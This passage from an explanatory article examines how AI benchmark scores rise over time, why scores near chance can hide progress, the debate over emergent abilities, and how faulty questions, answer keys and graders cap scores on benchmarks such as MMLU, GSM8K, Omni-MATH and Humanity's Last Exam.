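The clearest recent example is SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models add features to existing software. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, made up of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best score at the time was 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

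The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic later reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

| Benchmark | First and last score | Months | Logits gained | Logits per year | Implied rise time |
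|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% to 80.3% | 8 | 2.60 | 3.9 | 9 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41.3% | 13 | 3.31 | 3.1 | 11 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% to 74.2% | 22 | 3.50 | 1.9 | 17 months |

Humanity's Last Exam rose far more than the Remote Labor Index in percentage points. In logits, the two gained about the same amount, but the Remote Labor Index took little more than half as long.

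Each of these comparisons has weaknesses. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI does not name the two models or describe the software that ran them, so some of the gain may come from better software rather than better models. OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, so the ceiling is probably below 100%. Still, the scores cover almost the whole range from 20% to 80%, so estimating the rise time takes hardly any extrapolation.

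The two scores on Humanity's Last Exam come from different testers, and the early models answered without tools. Tools let a model look up facts and run calculations, which can raise its score a lot on questions about obscure knowledge. If Fable 5.2 had scored 64% without tools, for instance, the rate would be 1.6 logits a year and the rise time would be 20 months.

The Remote Labor Index figure is the least certain of the three, because the record has not reached 50% and the starting score is so low. Small errors in a score near zero become large on the logit scale. A first score of 4% would imply a rise time of 13 months, and 1.5% would imply 9. The result also depends heavily on Fable 5.2, which alone accounts for half of the final score, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21% in Anthropic's table. Grading is another source of error, because it is harder to judge whether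 a client would accept a piece of work than whether a program passes its tests.

Part of the difference in speed comes from when each record began. The Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, so its whole record falls within a period of fast progress. The ECI frontier rose by about 24 points between its two scores, compared with about 31 for Humanity's Last Exam. Dividing each benchmark's gain in logits by these rises gives slopes of 0.14 and 0.11 logits per point, which are much closer together than the yearly rates. At these slopes, a full rise would take about 20 ECI points on the Remote Labor Index and 25 on Humanity's Last Exam, both between the values for ARC-AGI and WeirdML. The Remote Labor Index and Humanity's Last Exam are among the 59 benchmarks used to calculate the ECI, so the comparison is slightly circular.

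### What lengthens or shortens a rise

Scores rise for longer on a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty, as METR's suite illustrates. Designers have some control over this. A benchmark that mixes one-minute tasks with week-long projects stays useful for years, but each improvement in the models raises its score only a little. A benchmark with a narrow range of difficulty separates similar models well, but only for a short time.

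Faster capability growth shortens the rise on every benchmark. Growth sped up from 6 points a year among older models to 22 points in the past year, which cut the rise time of an otherwise identical benchmark by almost three-quarters. Rise times from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to those of 2026.

Targeted training can make one benchmark rise faster than general capability would suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on three of the four measures it examined: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that these measures lean towards programming and mathematics tasks, where a program can check the answers. That makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, and developers have concentrated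 on them.

The remaining measure, an index built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, too little to rule out a speed-up.

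This affects the 2.5 years calculated for WeirdML. The formula assumes that progress on a benchmark keeps pace with the general index, but progress on WeirdML may have continued at its old rate while the index sped up. Its shallow slope could then be partly due to a lack of targeted training, as well as to any wide spread of difficulty. If developers started to train for it, the rest of the rise could be much faster than the slope implies.

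Tools and extra inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, can produce a sudden gain in capability. A one-time gain of Δ points partway through the rise shortens it by Δ/g years. When reasoning models arrived in September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for them started about 4.7 ECI points above its line for other models, equal to four months of progress at 14 points a year. A gain of that size would raise a score of 50% to 73% on ARC-AGI but only to 59% on WeirdML.

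When developers add more inference compute with every generation, the effect on scores looks the same as a faster steady pace of progress. The ECI includes this effect by design, since Epoch AI uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort.

Even a change of testing software can affect how long a rise appears to last. METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks with its old and new software and got time horizons of 9.2 and 6.0 minutes. The difference is 0.6 of a doubling, or between two and three months of progress at the 131-day pace. That is a substantial part of an eight-month rise, though only a small part of a three-year one.

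### Whether there is a typical duration

No single duration is typical. The three observed records imply rise times between 9 and 17 months, while the calculated rise times range from about half a year to almost six years, depending on the benchmark and the pace of progress. A reasonable first guess for a new benchmark in late 2026 is about a year from 20% to 80%, but the actual time could easily be half or twice that. The three observed rises probably make this guess too short, because people tend to quote benchmarks whose scores have moved a lot, and a benchmark still at 3% after two years would not be in the table.

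The length of the rise is somewhat steadier when measured in capability than in time. On the four benchmarks with an estimate in ECI points, the rise takes between 13 and 35 points, a range that does not depend on how fast the field is moving. Someone who knows a benchmark's slope can use the current rate of progress to convert its rise from points into months, but has to redo the conversion whenever that rate changes.

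## Scores near chance and the progress they hide

Rise times are measured from a score of 20%, so they leave out the period before that. Scores on some benchmarks stay near the floor for a long time. During that time, the frontier score can look the same whether models are improving steadily at the task or not improving at all.

### Chance and zero

The lowest score to expect is chance level on multiple-choice items and close to zero on open tasks, where a model has to write a number, a proof or a program. Guessing occasionally works on open tasks too. For example, answers in the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries.

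To compare the two kinds of benchmark, one can remove the points that guessing earns. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses on the others, with a chance c of being right. Its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

On GPQA Diamond, where c is 25%, the correction turns GPT-4's first score of 35.7% into 14%.

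Real models can also narrow down the options without identifying the answer. A model that ruled out two wrong options out of four on every item, and then guessed, would score 50%. The correction turns this into 33%, although the model can't narrow any item down to one answer.

Corrected scores can also be negative. Epoch AI measured mean scores of 15% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and 13% for open-mistral-7b on GPQA Diamond, which correction lowers to −13% and −16%. Like Yi-34B-Chat, these models scored below chance because they gave answers in the wrong format. A model that guesses at random and follows the format 60% of the time would score 15%. If its successor still guessed but always followed the format, the score would rise to 25% without any gain in scientific knowledge.

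Item response theory handles guessing with a third parameter. The three-parameter model, as Stanford AIMS Lab presents it, is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where c is about 0.25 for an item with four options. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is now 62.5% instead of 50%. Subtracting c and dividing by 1 − c gives back the two-parameter formula, so the correction for guessing restores a curve that runs from 0 to 1. The uncorrected curve has only three-quarters of the height to climb, and the same gain in capability therefore moves the score less than it would on an open version of the question.

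### Noise near the floor

A small gain near the floor can easily be luck. The standard error of a score s on n items is √(s(1 − s)/n), which for one run of GPQA Diamond at the chance level is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 198) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

A model that only guesses will score between 19% and 31% in about 95% of runs. A model has to know about 8% of the answers to stand out clearly from the guessers. The frontier score makes this problem worse because it records the luckiest result. If 20 models all guessed, the best would score about 31% on average, and the progress curve would show a small rise before any model knew any of the answers.

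The formula fails on open tasks when the score is zero, because it gives a standard error of zero. A better measure of uncertainty is the highest true success rate at which a zero would not be surprising. A model that solves each task with probability p fails all n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. For 41 tasks this is 5% when p is about 7%, so a score of zero is still consistent with a true rate of about 7%. A model could improve twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, and still have a 44% chance of scoring zero.

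Repeated runs remove part of this noise. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a model, unlike a human test-taker, can take the same item many times without remembering it, so the share of successful attempts estimates its chance of solving that item. Averaging 16 runs, Epoch AI's usual number for GPQA Diamond, cuts a random guesser's standard error from 3.1 points to 0.8. If a model failed all 41 open tasks in each of 16 runs, the upper limit for its success rate on those tasks would drop from 7% to about 0.5%.

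More runs don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions, however. A model that always solves the same half of 198 questions gets the same score every time, but its score on a fresh set of 198 similar questions would still have a standard error of 3.6 points. More runs don't remove systematic faults either. Sixteen runs gave a precise score for Yi-34B-Chat, but that score still wasn't a measure of scientific knowledge.

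In 2025 Epoch AI ran Google's Deep Think ten times on each of two hard problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and got no correct solution. Ten failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26% on each problem, and results on two problems are weak evidence of how the model would do on others of similar difficulty.

### All-or-nothing marking

Even a perfectly precise score can hide progress if it gives no credit for partly correct work. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each step with the same reliability, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is the reliability to the tenth power:

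| Reliability per step | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ten-step tasks | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 11% | 60% | 90% |

The reliabilities in the table are almost evenly spaced on the logit scale, so they roughly represent steady progress. The improvement from 20% to 50% would not show up on an ordinary benchmark. The next improvement adds 11 points to the score, and the one after that adds almost 50. The way tasks are marked can by itself produce a flat start and a steep rise, even if every task is equally hard.

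A model that gets each of ten steps right 50% of the time scores about 0.1% if the steps are independent. If it tended to get either all ten right or all ten wrong, its score would be close to 50%. Real tasks fall between these two cases.

Partial credit would reveal the early gains, because the average share of correct steps rises from 20% to 50% and 80% while the all-or-nothing score is still low. This only works if someone defines and checks the steps, and if the credit reflects real progress towards a solution. On one of the hardest problems of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, graders gave OpenAI's o3-mini half a point out of seven for a largely incomplete solution that started in roughly the right direction. Epoch AI did not count this as meaningful progress. That seems right, since a plausible first line is much easier to write than a proof.

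### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about what flat starts mean. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected previously reported cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then jumped.

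GPT-3's score on addition, subtraction and multiplication with two- and three-digit numbers stayed close to zero until training compute reached 2 × 10²² operations, then jumped. The score of Google's LaMDA jumped at 10²³ operations. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

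One of their cases shows how easily people can misread a flat start. The Word in Context benchmark asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected its architecture or training method was unsuitable. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

Wei and colleagues also measured cross-entropy loss on six tasks. This loss is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and it improved among small models whose scores were still near random. But Wei and colleagues doubted that a lack of partial credit could fully explain the jumps in scores, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks without intermediate steps.

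#### A matter of metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Their reasoning is the same as in the ten-step example, with tokens (the word fragments or digits that a model writes one at a time) in place of steps. If p is the chance of getting one token right and the answer has L tokens, then

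share of fully correct answers ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

As p rises smoothly, the first measure stays flat and then shoots up when L is large, while the second improves steadily.

They tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance jumped on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest model was above chance on the all-or-nothing measure. Its score had looked like zero because the earlier tests had too few problems.

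They also examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those metrics. In a more direct test, they re-marked LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which accounts for the probability a model gives to each option, and the jumps disappeared.

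The experiments on arithmetic are convincing, but the jump in correct answers is still real. A sum with three of its four digits right is wrong, so someone who needs correct sums will see little benefit until p is high. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some claimed emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, but they didn't claim that language models could never have emergent abilities.

#### Measuring tiny pass rates

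If the metric is changed, the new one may not measure what people care about. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the original pass-or-fail marking but measured the pass rate far more finely in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer an item repeatedly until it passes once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If it takes K attempts to get r passes, the estimated pass rate is r/K.

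They trained models with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and found pass rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, which rose steadily with size. On Emoji Movie, where models have to name a film from a string of emojis, the largest model passed in only 0.26% of attempts. An ordinary test would probably have recorded a zero. The pass rates on three tasks closely followed the formula

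pass rate = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. Fits to the smaller models predicted the largest model's pass rate to within 0.05% of its value in the best case and 19% in the worst.

Heavy sampling also has limits, because a model given enough attempts will produce short answers by accident. Hu and colleagues therefore had to remove films whose titles are common words, such as "It". For the same reason, they did not apply the method to multiple-choice items, where a guesser passes after four attempts on average.

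Hu and colleagues also found tasks that didn't follow the formula. On five of eight tasks that required models to learn an unusual pattern from a few examples, pass rates accelerated as the models grew. The other three lacked enough data because the smallest models never passed. Compounding steps cannot explain the acceleration, since the researchers proved that when each step in a chain follows the formula, the pass rate for the whole chain either follows it too or grows more slowly. They suggested that larger models develop a second, better way of solving the task, which takes over from the first. Their evidence for this is thin, because it consists mainly of a curve that fits better but has more parameters.

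### Why multiple choice is different

Answering a multiple-choice question takes only one step, so compounding cannot explain the flat starts on these tests. A model might still give the right answer a gradually higher probability before it starts to choose it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for such gains on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score at intermediate stages of training. All three improved only after the model's loss on general text fell below a threshold.

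A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, where lower is better. If its probabilities stay even, its score stays at 0.75, and there is no hidden progress for another metric to reveal. This result doesn't fit well with the earlier finding for LaMDA. The mismatch suggests that the Brier score removes the jump on some multiple-choice tasks but not others.

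*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) then showed that multiple-choice marking also makes progress erratic. The researchers tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and checked how closely several measures of performance tracked training compute on each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model's log-probability for the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. When the researchers compared that probability with those of the listed wrong options, the share fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered it further.

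A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if the remaining 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options, but wrongly if one of them gets all of it. With more compute, the probabilities of the correct and the wrong options both tend to rise, by amounts that vary widely. These shifts don't cancel out across questions, and using the Brier score doesn't help much because it also depends on the wrong options.

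In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed that jumps can also come from chance differences between training runs. They reset the last layer of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to random values and trained the model further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating this with 80 random starts. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. A model three times as large scored around chance or better in every run with the 10% mixture.

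The two groups remained visible when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. Developers usually train one model of each size, so the score can jump when one run happens to land in the upper group, even though the probability of landing there had been rising gradually. The experiment imitates full training by damaging and repairing a finished model, so it doesn't show how often such jumps occur in frontier models. Still, it shows that the first jump on a multiple-choice test may come from learning the format.

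### Which flat starts hide steady gains

The older dispute concerned models now far behind the frontier, but its methods are still useful for new benchmarks. A flat start is most likely to hide steady gains when a task requires a long answer or many steps and gives no partial credit. The pass rate is then tiny rather than zero, and sampling many answers can reveal it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute, if training text grows in proportion to model size. Hu and colleagues found much the same relationship for model size. The relationship may not hold everywhere, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of such laws extrapolate reliably.

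When even heavy sampling produces no passes, researchers can make the tasks easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution with the final answer removed. The models saw either the opening of the solution or the whole text with random words hidden. The models came from a single series, were trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations, and were tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, their scores stayed at the floor until 10²² operations. When half the words of the solution were visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%, so differences between models appeared with about a thousand times less compute.

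Scores rose smoothly with the size of the hint, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones at every hint size. This suggests that the smaller models were getting better at the problems even while their scores without hints stayed flat. One attempt per question with a hint also ranked models of nearly equal strength as accurately as five attempts without one. However, the method needs a correct worked solution for every problem, and finishing someone else's solution isn't quite the same skill as finding one's own.

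Other flat starts hide little or no progress. When Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers, those with only one layer added perfectly at the lengths used in training but never learned to add longer numbers, however wide the networks were. When the researchers added layers and kept the width fixed, highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers. Partial credit would not have given much warning, because a continuous measure of error showed the same split between success and failure.

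The frontier score alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. If pass rates, partial credit and scores on easier versions of the tasks are all rising, models are probably improving even though the frontier score is flat. If those measures are flat too, there may be no progress, though a new method could change that quickly.

### Questions that models have already failed

Scores on some benchmarks start near the floor by design. Humanity's Last Exam tested candidate questions on leading models and screened out those the models could already answer. This keeps a new benchmark from being too easy, but it also pushes the first scores below what the same models would get on unfiltered questions of the same kind.

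Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions and two equally capable models, A and B. Each solves 100 of the questions, or 10%, and 50 of those are solved by both. If the designers discard every question that A solves, 900 remain. A now scores 0%, and B solves 50 of the 900, or 5.6%. If B came out a few months after A, the progress curve would show a gain of more than five points between two models of equal ability.

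Luck has a similar effect. Suppose instead that A has a 50% chance on each of 200 questions and no chance on the other 800. One round of filtering removes about 100 of those 200. When A takes the finished test, it solves about half of the remaining 100, all of which it failed during filtering, so it also scores 5.6%.

On multiple-choice items, filtering can even push scores below chance. It favours questions with a wrong option that models tend to choose, and a model that keeps choosing that option does worse than one that guesses. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give truthful answers, is an older example. According to Wei and colleagues, its designers selected questions against GPT-3, and no size of GPT-3 scored above chance. DeepMind's Gopher models weren't used in the selection, but only the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored above chance, by more than 20 points. Wei and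 colleagues list this jump as an emergent ability. The filter may have caused part of the flat start, if the smaller Gopher models made the same mistakes as GPT-3.

Adding more questions doesn't solve this problem. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, so a score of 8% has a standard error of only about half a percentage point. A rise from 4% to 8% would be statistically clear, but it could still come from a new model making different mistakes from the models used to filter the questions. The later rise to 74.2% is much too large to explain this way.

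Filtering also changes the shape of the curve, because it removes mostly the easier questions, which would have raised the score gradually during the slow start. Without them, the score stays near the floor for longer, and its eventual rise looks more sudden than the improvement in the models.

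## How faulty questions cap the score

Screening questions against models makes a benchmark harder, but it does not make the answer key right. On an item with a wrong key, a model that gives the correct answer loses the point. If e is the share of faulty items, and m is the chance that a flawless model's answer matches the key on one of them, the benchmark's ceiling is

ceiling = (1 − e) + e·m

If 5% of a benchmark's items are faulty and a model matches the answer key on none of them, the highest score it can get is 95%. If it matches the key on a fifth of them, by luck or by reproducing the key's mistake, that maximum rises to 96%.

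Faulty items hardly affect the early part of a curve. If 5% of the items are faulty (e = 5%) and a model earns no credit on them, a model that solves 40% of the sound items scores 38%. A model that solves 98% of the sound items scores 93.1%, and the faulty items account for 5 of the 6.9 missing points.

Faulty items distort comparisons between strong models. Suppose again that 5% of the items are faulty and that every model is marked wrong on all of them. A rise from 90% to 93% looks like a 30% cut in errors, from ten per hundred questions to seven. But five errors in each case come from the faulty items, so the models' own errors fall from five to two, a cut of 60%. On the logit scale, the rise is 0.39 units using raw scores and 0.95 using scores first divided by the ceiling. Raw scores therefore understate progress near the end of the curve.

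The correction depends heavily on e, which is rarely known to within a percentage point. The same rise removes 43% of the real errors if 3% of the items are faulty, and 75% if 6% are.

### How different faults bend the curve

A flawless model does not lose the same amount on every faulty item:

| Fault | Expected score of a flawless model on such items |
|---|---|
| Wrong key, though one option is right | 0% |
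| Two right options, only one of them in the key | 50% |
| No right option among four | 25%, if it guesses |
| Ambiguous question | anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how often it reads the question as the writer did |
| Faulty grader | depends on how it words its answers |

If 9 of 100 four-option questions are faulty, the ceiling can still be above 91%, because a model can get some of the faulty ones right by chance. For example, three might have the wrong answer marked as correct, four might have two right options with only one marked correct, and two might have no right option. A model that knows the material would lose all three points on the first group. By guessing, it would lose an average of two points on the second and 1.5 on the third, so the ceiling is 93.5%.

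On items with wrong answer keys, a model that knows the right answer scores zero, while one that guesses among four options scores 25%, so gains in capability lower this part of the score. Items with two right options add noise, because equally good models gain or miss the point by chance. Attempts to make a test harder can create such items. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, includes extra wrong options written by a language model, and *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that this left some questions with several right answers.

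Ambiguous questions cap the score less firmly, because a model can learn how question writers usually think and keep gaining points without knowing more about the subject. Grading faults can cap different models at different scores, and a better grader can suddenly raise scores with no change in the models.

### Audits of MMLU and older benchmarks

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 random questions from each of 30 MMLU subjects. They asked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key listed that option. Where possible, they traced the question to its original source. More than 9% of the 3,000 questions were faulty. Some chemistry questions had lost an option when they were copied, and an econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that wasn't in the text.

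In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. In a question about how best to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, the marked answer was to send European and American army teams to West Africa rather than to rebuild health services and train staff.

Faulty questions held down scores in virology. Ten leading models of the time all scored between 53% and 56% on the full set of questions, but between 84% and 93% on the sound ones alone. The full-set scores could therefore be mistaken for a plateau in the models' knowledge. GPT-4o's scores of 56% and 91% imply that it matched the answer key on about 30% of the faulty questions, little more than guessing would give. At that rate, a model that answered every sound question correctly would have scored only 60% overall.

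In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the answer key. That is plausible for formal logic, where many of the listed answers were wrong. In law, a common fault was that the question did not name a jurisdiction, and a model that defaulted to American law could give the expected answer without having seen the question.

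In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions to produce "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible. The method misses a faulty question if all the models agree with its key, so the true number of faults may be higher.

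Their figures can be used to estimate how often models matched the answer key on faulty questions, and what a flawless model would score if it matched the key equally often on them. The table compares three of their samples with MMLU's virology questions. SVAMP, like GSM8K, contains school mathematics problems, and TabFact contains true-or-false claims about tables.

| Sample | Faulty items | Ceiling with no matches | Matches with the key on faulty items | Implied ceiling |
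|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU virology (GPT-4o) | 57% | 43% | 30% | 60% |
| TabFact (average model) | 15% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| SVAMP (average model) | 10% | 90% | 52% | 95% |
| GSM8K (average model) | 9% | 91% | 82% | 98% |

About 9% of the sampled GSM8K questions were faulty, yet the average model scored 97% before the clean-up. Models usually gave the answer the writer intended, even when the question was sloppily worded. The share of faulty questions is therefore a poor estimate of how far the ceiling is below 100%, unless the kinds of fault are also known.

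The clean-up also revealed real mistakes that had gone unnoticed behind high scores. Faulty questions caused 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP and 48% on GSM8K, but only 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics. Almost every model tested, all from January 2025 or earlier, still made mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark. In one story, someone stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", and many models failed to work out that "it" meant the coffee.

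### Finding faulty items from response patterns

Checking thousands of specialised questions by hand takes a lot of work. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to find suspicious questions. If the one-parameter formula from item response theory holds, models that solve one question should also tend to do better on every other question. When weak models solve a question that strong models miss, the answer key or the grader may be wrong.

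The researchers calculated each item's average correlation with all the others. Reviewers, including two doctors for the medical questions, then checked the 50 most suspicious items on each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the checked items had real faults. That figure covers only the most suspicious items, not the whole benchmark. On GSM8K, the researchers used the method to find 16 faulty questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed.

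Many of the faults on GSM8K were in the grading. For one question whose answer was seven dollars, the grading program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Truong and colleagues had a language model review the first 100 questions and people check its verdicts, and found about 30 invalid questions. About 93% of these had a grading fault rather than a bad question or answer key, so audits that look only at questions and keys would miss most of them.

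The method needs answers from many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It also raises false alarms when a sound question tests a different skill from the rest. It loses power near the ceiling because almost all strong models give the same answers. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested other statistical warning signs on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had marked as faulty. The signs caught between two and four of the nine, so a clean result from such a test is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound.

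An AI model can also do the checking. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 medical questions. Most were ones that the leading models disagreed on or that all twelve models in the study got wrong. Claude chose its own answer before judging the answer key and did not see the other models' answers. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised every model's score by two to three points but barely changed their ranking. Gema and colleagues had found larger changes in rank, but only in the MMLU subjects with the most faults.

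The same audit shows why agreement among models does not prove that an answer key is wrong. On 94 of the questions that no model had solved, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Claude found a fault in 59 of these questions, but its own answer matched the majority's in only 45. Models can have the same gap in their knowledge, and an AI auditor may have it too.

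### When the grader is wrong

Open questions need a judge to decide whether two differently written answers mean the same thing. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) audited both the questions and the judge of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. The judge, Omni-Judge, is a language model trained for this task.

A mathematician read every problem twice and edited 14.6% of them, but this figure includes formatting repairs, so it overstates how many problems were seriously faulty. A better measure is the 5.6% of problems that models cannot solve from the text or that a judge cannot mark against a short final answer. These include 115 problems that ask for a proof, 61 that rely on an image and 54 that ask for an estimate. GPT-5 correctly replied that information was missing on 28 of the 61 image problems. Omni-Judge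 marked 27 of these replies wrong, and a second judge, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 wrong.

The researchers then compared the two judges on the remaining 4,181 problems. The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians checked 100 of these cases. Among the checked cases where the benchmark itself was not at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it failed to recognise equivalent answers. In one case, it rejected a correct answer that differed from the reference only in how far a fraction was simplified. Even so, GPT-5's total score was almost the same with either judge, so Omni-Judge's errors in each direction must have largely cancelled out.

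For other models, Omni-Judge's errors did not cancel out. It scored three of the five models lower than GPT-5 mini did, by about three points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 7 to 12 points on the hardest quarter. With GPT-5 mini as judge, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place. A weak judge can flatten the top of a curve just as models begin to solve the hardest problems.

A better judge cannot fix errors in the reference answers. One problem asks for all pairs of whole numbers satisfying a certain condition, and its reference answer lists four. GPT-5 gave a general formula that also covers (9, 2), which satisfies the condition but is missing from the list. The judge, GPT-5 mini, had been told to trust the reference, so it marked the better answer wrong. In the checked sample, 14 of the 100 disagreements involved a faulty problem or reference answer, even though the mathematician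 had already cleaned the problem statements.

Ballon and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's questions and judge can make scores level off lower than people expect. Their data cover five models at one point in time, so they show the mechanism but not an actual plateau.

Multiple-choice tests can also have grading problems. *The Metanym Game* (2026) regraded GPQA Diamond responses and gave credit only when a model clearly stated its final answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 80.8% to 77.3%, a difference of seven questions.

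### Humanity's Last Exam

Unless designers review the questions carefully, discarding those that models seem to answer correctly can greatly increase the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys. If the models solve 60% of the sound questions, 380 of those remain after filtering. All 50 faulty questions remain too, because the models' correct answers to them are marked wrong, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 12%. If the models solve 90% of the sound questions, it rises to 34%.

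Humanity's Last Exam went through such a filter. Its reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. After the benchmark's release, researchers at FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong, according to Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions that require several steps of reasoning and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

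If these rates held for the whole exam, a model that never matched a wrong answer key could score at most 70% to 84%. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% would then be near or above that limit. But the two audits cover only some subjects, and neither establishes the error rate for mathematics or the humanities.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) describes an attempt to repair the exam. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections for each flawed but fixable question, and another group of experts chose or combined them. In all, 1,143 of the 2,500 questions were revised. According to the paper's abstract, reposted by Wizwand, another 668 passed the first check and 689 remained uncertain. A revision could change a question's wording or worked solution as well as its answer, so the 46% of questions revised is not a measure of how many answers were wrong.

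A newer version, HLE-Diamond, contains 1,000 refined and updated questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis. It should have a higher ceiling, but its scores belong on a separate progress curve from scores on the old exam.

### GPQA Diamond as a test case

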